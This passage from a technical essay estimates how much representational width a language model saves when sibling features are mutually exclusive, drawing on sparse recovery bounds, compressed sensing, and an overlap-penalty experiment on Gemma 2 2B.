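The number of bits that fit into one dimension depends on precision, and with unlimited precision a single dimension could hold any number. For $m$ coordinates that range from $-R$ to $R$, with distinguishable values at least $\delta$ apart, Shi and colleagues give a limit of $m\log_2(1 + 2R/\delta)$ bits. A coordinate between −1 and 1 holds 4.4 bits if its values are 0.1 apart and 7.7 if they are 0.01 apart. The 1.37 bits from the ten siblings would take up 0.31 of a dimension at the wider spacing and 0.18 at the narrower one.

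Geometrically, two dimensions are enough for the ten siblings if only one is active at a time, at full strength. They can be placed evenly on a circle, with neighbours 36° apart. The active feature's readout is then 1 and its neighbours' readouts are 0.81, so a threshold of 0.9 identifies it correctly. If all combinations of the ten features can occur and thresholds must read every one correctly, ten dimensions are necessary. This is because each feature's own contribution to its readout must exceed the combined size of its overlaps with the other nine, and a ten-by-ten table of overlaps with this property has full rank.

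So exclusivity saves eight dimensions here but only 1.37 bits. If the group is active on 1% of inputs, exclusivity still saves eight dimensions by this standard, but almost no bits. The saving in dimensions is this large because the standard requires correct readouts even for combinations of independent features that almost never occur. If rare errors are acceptable, ten rare independent features can share the circle nearly as well as exclusive ones.

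### The width needed to recover a few active features

A fairer baseline is what sparsity saves without exclusivity. When at most $k$ of $d$ features are active on any input, a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of the activation can recover the active features from a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(d/k)$, if the feature directions are suitable.

A single linear readout needs more width. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that a width proportional to $k^2 \log d$ is enough to read every feature to within a fixed error $\varepsilon$. If no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features can shift a readout by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Random directions have overlaps this small once the width is of order $k^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$. They also prove that any choice of directions and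 readouts needs a width of at least order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{d}{k}$, which is not much smaller. The same lower bound applies to yes-or-no features read with a threshold, so adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid it.

The widest GPT-2 autoencoder from the earlier counts has $d = 49{,}152$ latents, of which about $k = 30$ are active per token. With natural logarithms and all constant factors set to 1, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 220 and $k^2\log d$ is about 9,700, whereas giving every feature its own dimension would take 49,152. The constants could change the first two numbers considerably, but sparsity clearly saves a very large number of dimensions even without exclusivity.

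### Exclusivity as structured sparsity

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, has a way to estimate the additional saving. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, consider signals in which only certain sets of entries can be nonzero together. For random directions, a sufficient width is proportional to

$$\ln(\text{number of allowed sets}) + k\ln\frac{12}{\delta}$$

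plus small terms, where $\delta$ is the permitted distortion of a signal's squared length. Exclusivity reduces the first term because it rules out some sets.

Without exclusivity, there are roughly $(ed/k)^k$ sets of $k$ active features. If the features form $k$ equal groups with exactly one active member each, there are $(d/k)^k$ such sets. The natural logarithms of these counts differ by $k$, or 1.44 bits per active feature, which is the same limit as for a single large group. With $k = 30$ and $d = 49{,}152$, the first term falls from about 252 to 222, or 12%. When the second term is included with $\delta = 0.1$, the sufficient width falls by about 8%.

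Even this estimate may overstate the saving. The recovery guarantee of Baraniuk and colleagues requires the directions to preserve the lengths of sums of up to four allowed signals, and such a sum can contain four siblings from one group. If we count the sets of features that can appear in these sums, exclusivity reduces the logarithm of the count by only about 6%.

Other kinds of structure save far more. Baraniuk and colleagues study signals whose active entries form a connected tree, so that an entry can be active only if its parent is. A width proportional to $k$ is then enough, however large $d$ is. A binary tree has fewer than $4^k$ connected sets of $k$ entries that include the root, so for $k = 30$ the logarithm of the count is below 42. Signals whose active entries come in blocks also need much less width. In both cases, one active feature helps to predict which others are active.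 Under exclusivity, an active feature only rules others out, and when few features are active, nearly all of them are absent anyway. The dependence between "dog" and "animal" could therefore save a network more width than the one between Monday and Tuesday.

Violations of exclusivity change little in this framework. If a signal breaks the assumed structure slightly, the additional error in Baraniuk and colleagues' guarantee is proportional to the size of the part that doesn't fit. For arbitrary violations, the ordinary width for $k$ active features is enough. That width is only slightly larger than the width needed for exclusive groups, so making a network with random directions about 8% wider could protect it against every violation.

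*Structured Sparsity* (2015) uses a form of exclusivity to locate a neuron's spikes from compressed recordings, requiring any two spikes to be at least a set gap apart. A decoder that enforced this rule found most spike positions exactly, while a method that only favoured sparse solutions sometimes reported several spikes within the gap. So exclusivity can help a decoder reject false detections even when the saving estimated from the number of allowed sets is modest.

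### Ruling out the worst collisions

These counts arguably understate the value of exclusivity. They assume random directions and a decoder that searches for an explanation, but a network can learn its directions, and its next layer uses something closer to a fixed readout. For such a readout, the required width grows with $k^2$ because of the worst combinations of features. In Garg and colleagues' proof, if the width is too small, at least $2k$ other features each shift some feature's readout by more than $\varepsilon/k$. At least $k$ of them shift it the same way, so the error exceeds $\varepsilon$ if those $k$ are active together, which can't happen if they are siblings.

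For a linear readout, exclusivity can reduce the required width by a factor of $k$. Suppose again that the features form $k$ exclusive groups, and that each group has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. Only one feature is active in each subspace, so the bound for a single active feature applies, and each subspace needs a width of order $\log(d/k)$. The total width is then of order $k\log(d/k)$.

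This calculation assumes that every group is always active. If only $k$ of $G$ groups are active on a typical token, separate subspaces still need about $G\log(d/G)$ dimensions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, that improves on the general bound only when $G$ is below $k^2$, which is 900 for $k = 30$. Separate subspaces make sense for the current token or the position in the text, which always have a value. A group such as the weekdays, which is inactive on nearly every token, would have to share its plane with other rare groups, and exclusivity within a group doesn't prevent interference between groups.

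The worst combinations may also be too rare to matter. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, study random directions with a threshold on each readout. When the active features are chosen at random, the width needed to read all of them correctly, with high probability, is close to

$$k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(d-k)}\right)^2$$

for large $k$ and $d/k$. For $k = 30$ and $d = 49{,}152$, this gives about 1,600 dimensions, and it grows roughly in proportion to $k$ instead of $k^2$. The quadratic cost returns when an adversary can choose the active features after seeing the directions. Li, Jiang and colleagues show this for a related task, detecting every pair of features that are both active, where random inputs need a width of order $k\log d$ when $k$ is small compared with $d$, and adversarial ones need $k^2\log d$.

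When the directions are random, exclusivity has no effect on interference. The directions are drawn independently of one another and of the input, so the chance of an error depends on how many features are active, not which ones. Thirty features from thirty exclusive groups interfere as much as thirty unrelated features, and two features from the same group interfere no more than any other pair. Exclusivity saves width for this kind of readout only if training arranges the directions to use it, and that arrangement increases interference when supposedly exclusive features occur together.

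Real text lies between random and adversarial inputs. Features that share a topic are often active together, so an unlucky set of overlaps within a topic could cause repeated errors. But training on such text also favors separating those features. These results suggest that most of the saving comes from having few active features. Exclusivity adds a little for typical groups and more for groups that nearly always have an active member.

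### From measured rates to an estimate

An estimate for a real model would need the following steps:

1. **Choose the unit and the features.** The unit should be one token's vector at one layer, because that is where directions interfere. The features need labels or some other outside evidence. Peng and colleagues prove that the most economical set of features is the true one, but only if all combinations of features occur, which is false for exclusive siblings.
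2. **Group the siblings.** Grouping by meaning tests whether concepts such as weekdays save space. Grouping by low lift would also find pairs such as Python code and romance novels.
3. **Measure violation rates together with strengths.** In an opposite pair, the squared error grows with the square of the weaker sibling's strength. A sibling present at a fifth of full strength on 5% of A's occurrences does as much damage as one at full strength on 0.2%.
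4. **Correct for the errors of the sparse autoencoder**, for example with planted co-occurrences.
5. **Compare the result with independence.** The corrected rate of 1.5% in the earlier example sounds low, but if both siblings are present on 1% of tokens, the lift is 1.5, so exclusivity saves nothing there.

A final step would convert the rates into dimensions. Researchers could record which features are active on each token, then make a second version of the data by shuffling each sibling's occurrences among tokens with similar topics, which keeps the frequencies but removes the exclusivity. They could then train small networks of different widths on both versions and find the width each version needs for every feature to reach the same $R^2$. The difference between the two widths would be the number of dimensions that exclusivity saves for that kind of readout and level of accuracy.

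The lists of active features matter because pairwise rates don't determine the errors in groups of three or more. Suppose A, B and C are each present on 10% of inputs, and each pair occurs together on 1%, exactly as often as independence predicts. Two very different data sets fit this description:

| | Only pairs occur | Only triples occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs with exactly one feature | 24% | 27% |
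| Inputs with exactly two | 3% | 0% |
| Inputs with all three | 0% | 1% |
| Total correlation | 0.002 bits | 0.061 bits |
| Average squared error in the triangle, ReLU readout | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| The same with the decoder that subtracts the smallest product | 0 | 0.030 |

The pairs and the triples have the same pairwise rates and lifts, but the triples cause twice the error with a simple readout, and a better decoder can correct only the pairs. Pairwise statistics therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Neither can the Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues fitted, because it has no separate term for triples. Larger groups have many more combinations to check, and most are too rare to count reliably.

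Nobody seems to have published a full estimate of how much capacity exclusivity saves in a real language model. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and none of them measures this saving. The closest is feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension effectively devoted to each direction. It is ½ for each direction in an opposite pair, ⅔ in a triangle and ⅖ in a pentagon, and the fractions can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. But it is calculated from the directions alone, so the same directions give the same value however often the features occur together.

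### Reducing overlap in a language model

Another approach is to reduce the overlap between features and see whether the model gets worse. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B in *Superposition Without Interference*. They took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and trained it further on mathematical problems with a penalty on the squared overlaps between its directions. They then fixed those directions, placed the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26 so that all information had to pass through it, and trained the rest of the model to work with it. They compared three penalty strengths with no penalty.

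The overlap fell as the penalty increased, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, didn't change significantly. To test interference, Miller and colleagues found latents for 12 male first names and replaced one name's latent with another's in 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared correctly in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while accuracy on the problems was about the same.

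Two broader measures of side effects gave a weaker result:

| Penalty | Overlap in wording with the unedited answer (higher is better) | Change in the active latents (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty improved both measures slightly, but the weaker ones made both worse. Less overlap therefore doesn't always mean fewer side effects.

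The directions still overlapped under the strongest penalty, as they must when they outnumber the dimensions. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap can't be lower than about 0.0205, according to a bound that Shi and colleagues review. Random directions come close to that, at about 0.0208. A penalty can therefore mainly remove larger overlaps, which are the kind that packing siblings into a small subspace would produce.

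Some of that larger overlap was evidently unnecessary, at least for school mathematics. If the model had badly needed the space saved by tight packing, spreading the directions out should have lowered its accuracy, but it didn't. However, mathematical problems use only some of the features a general model needs, and the rest of the model had a chance to adapt. Miller and colleagues didn't report whether accuracy on other kinds of text fell. They also replaced one name with another, so the test doesn't show what happens when a sentence needs both.

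The penalty also treats all overlaps alike, whether the two features never occur together or often do. A more informative test would penalise only overlaps between siblings in one model, and the same amount of overlap between unrelated features in another. If exclusivity saves a useful amount of space, the first model should lose more accuracy than the second, and the gap should widen as the number of dimensions falls.
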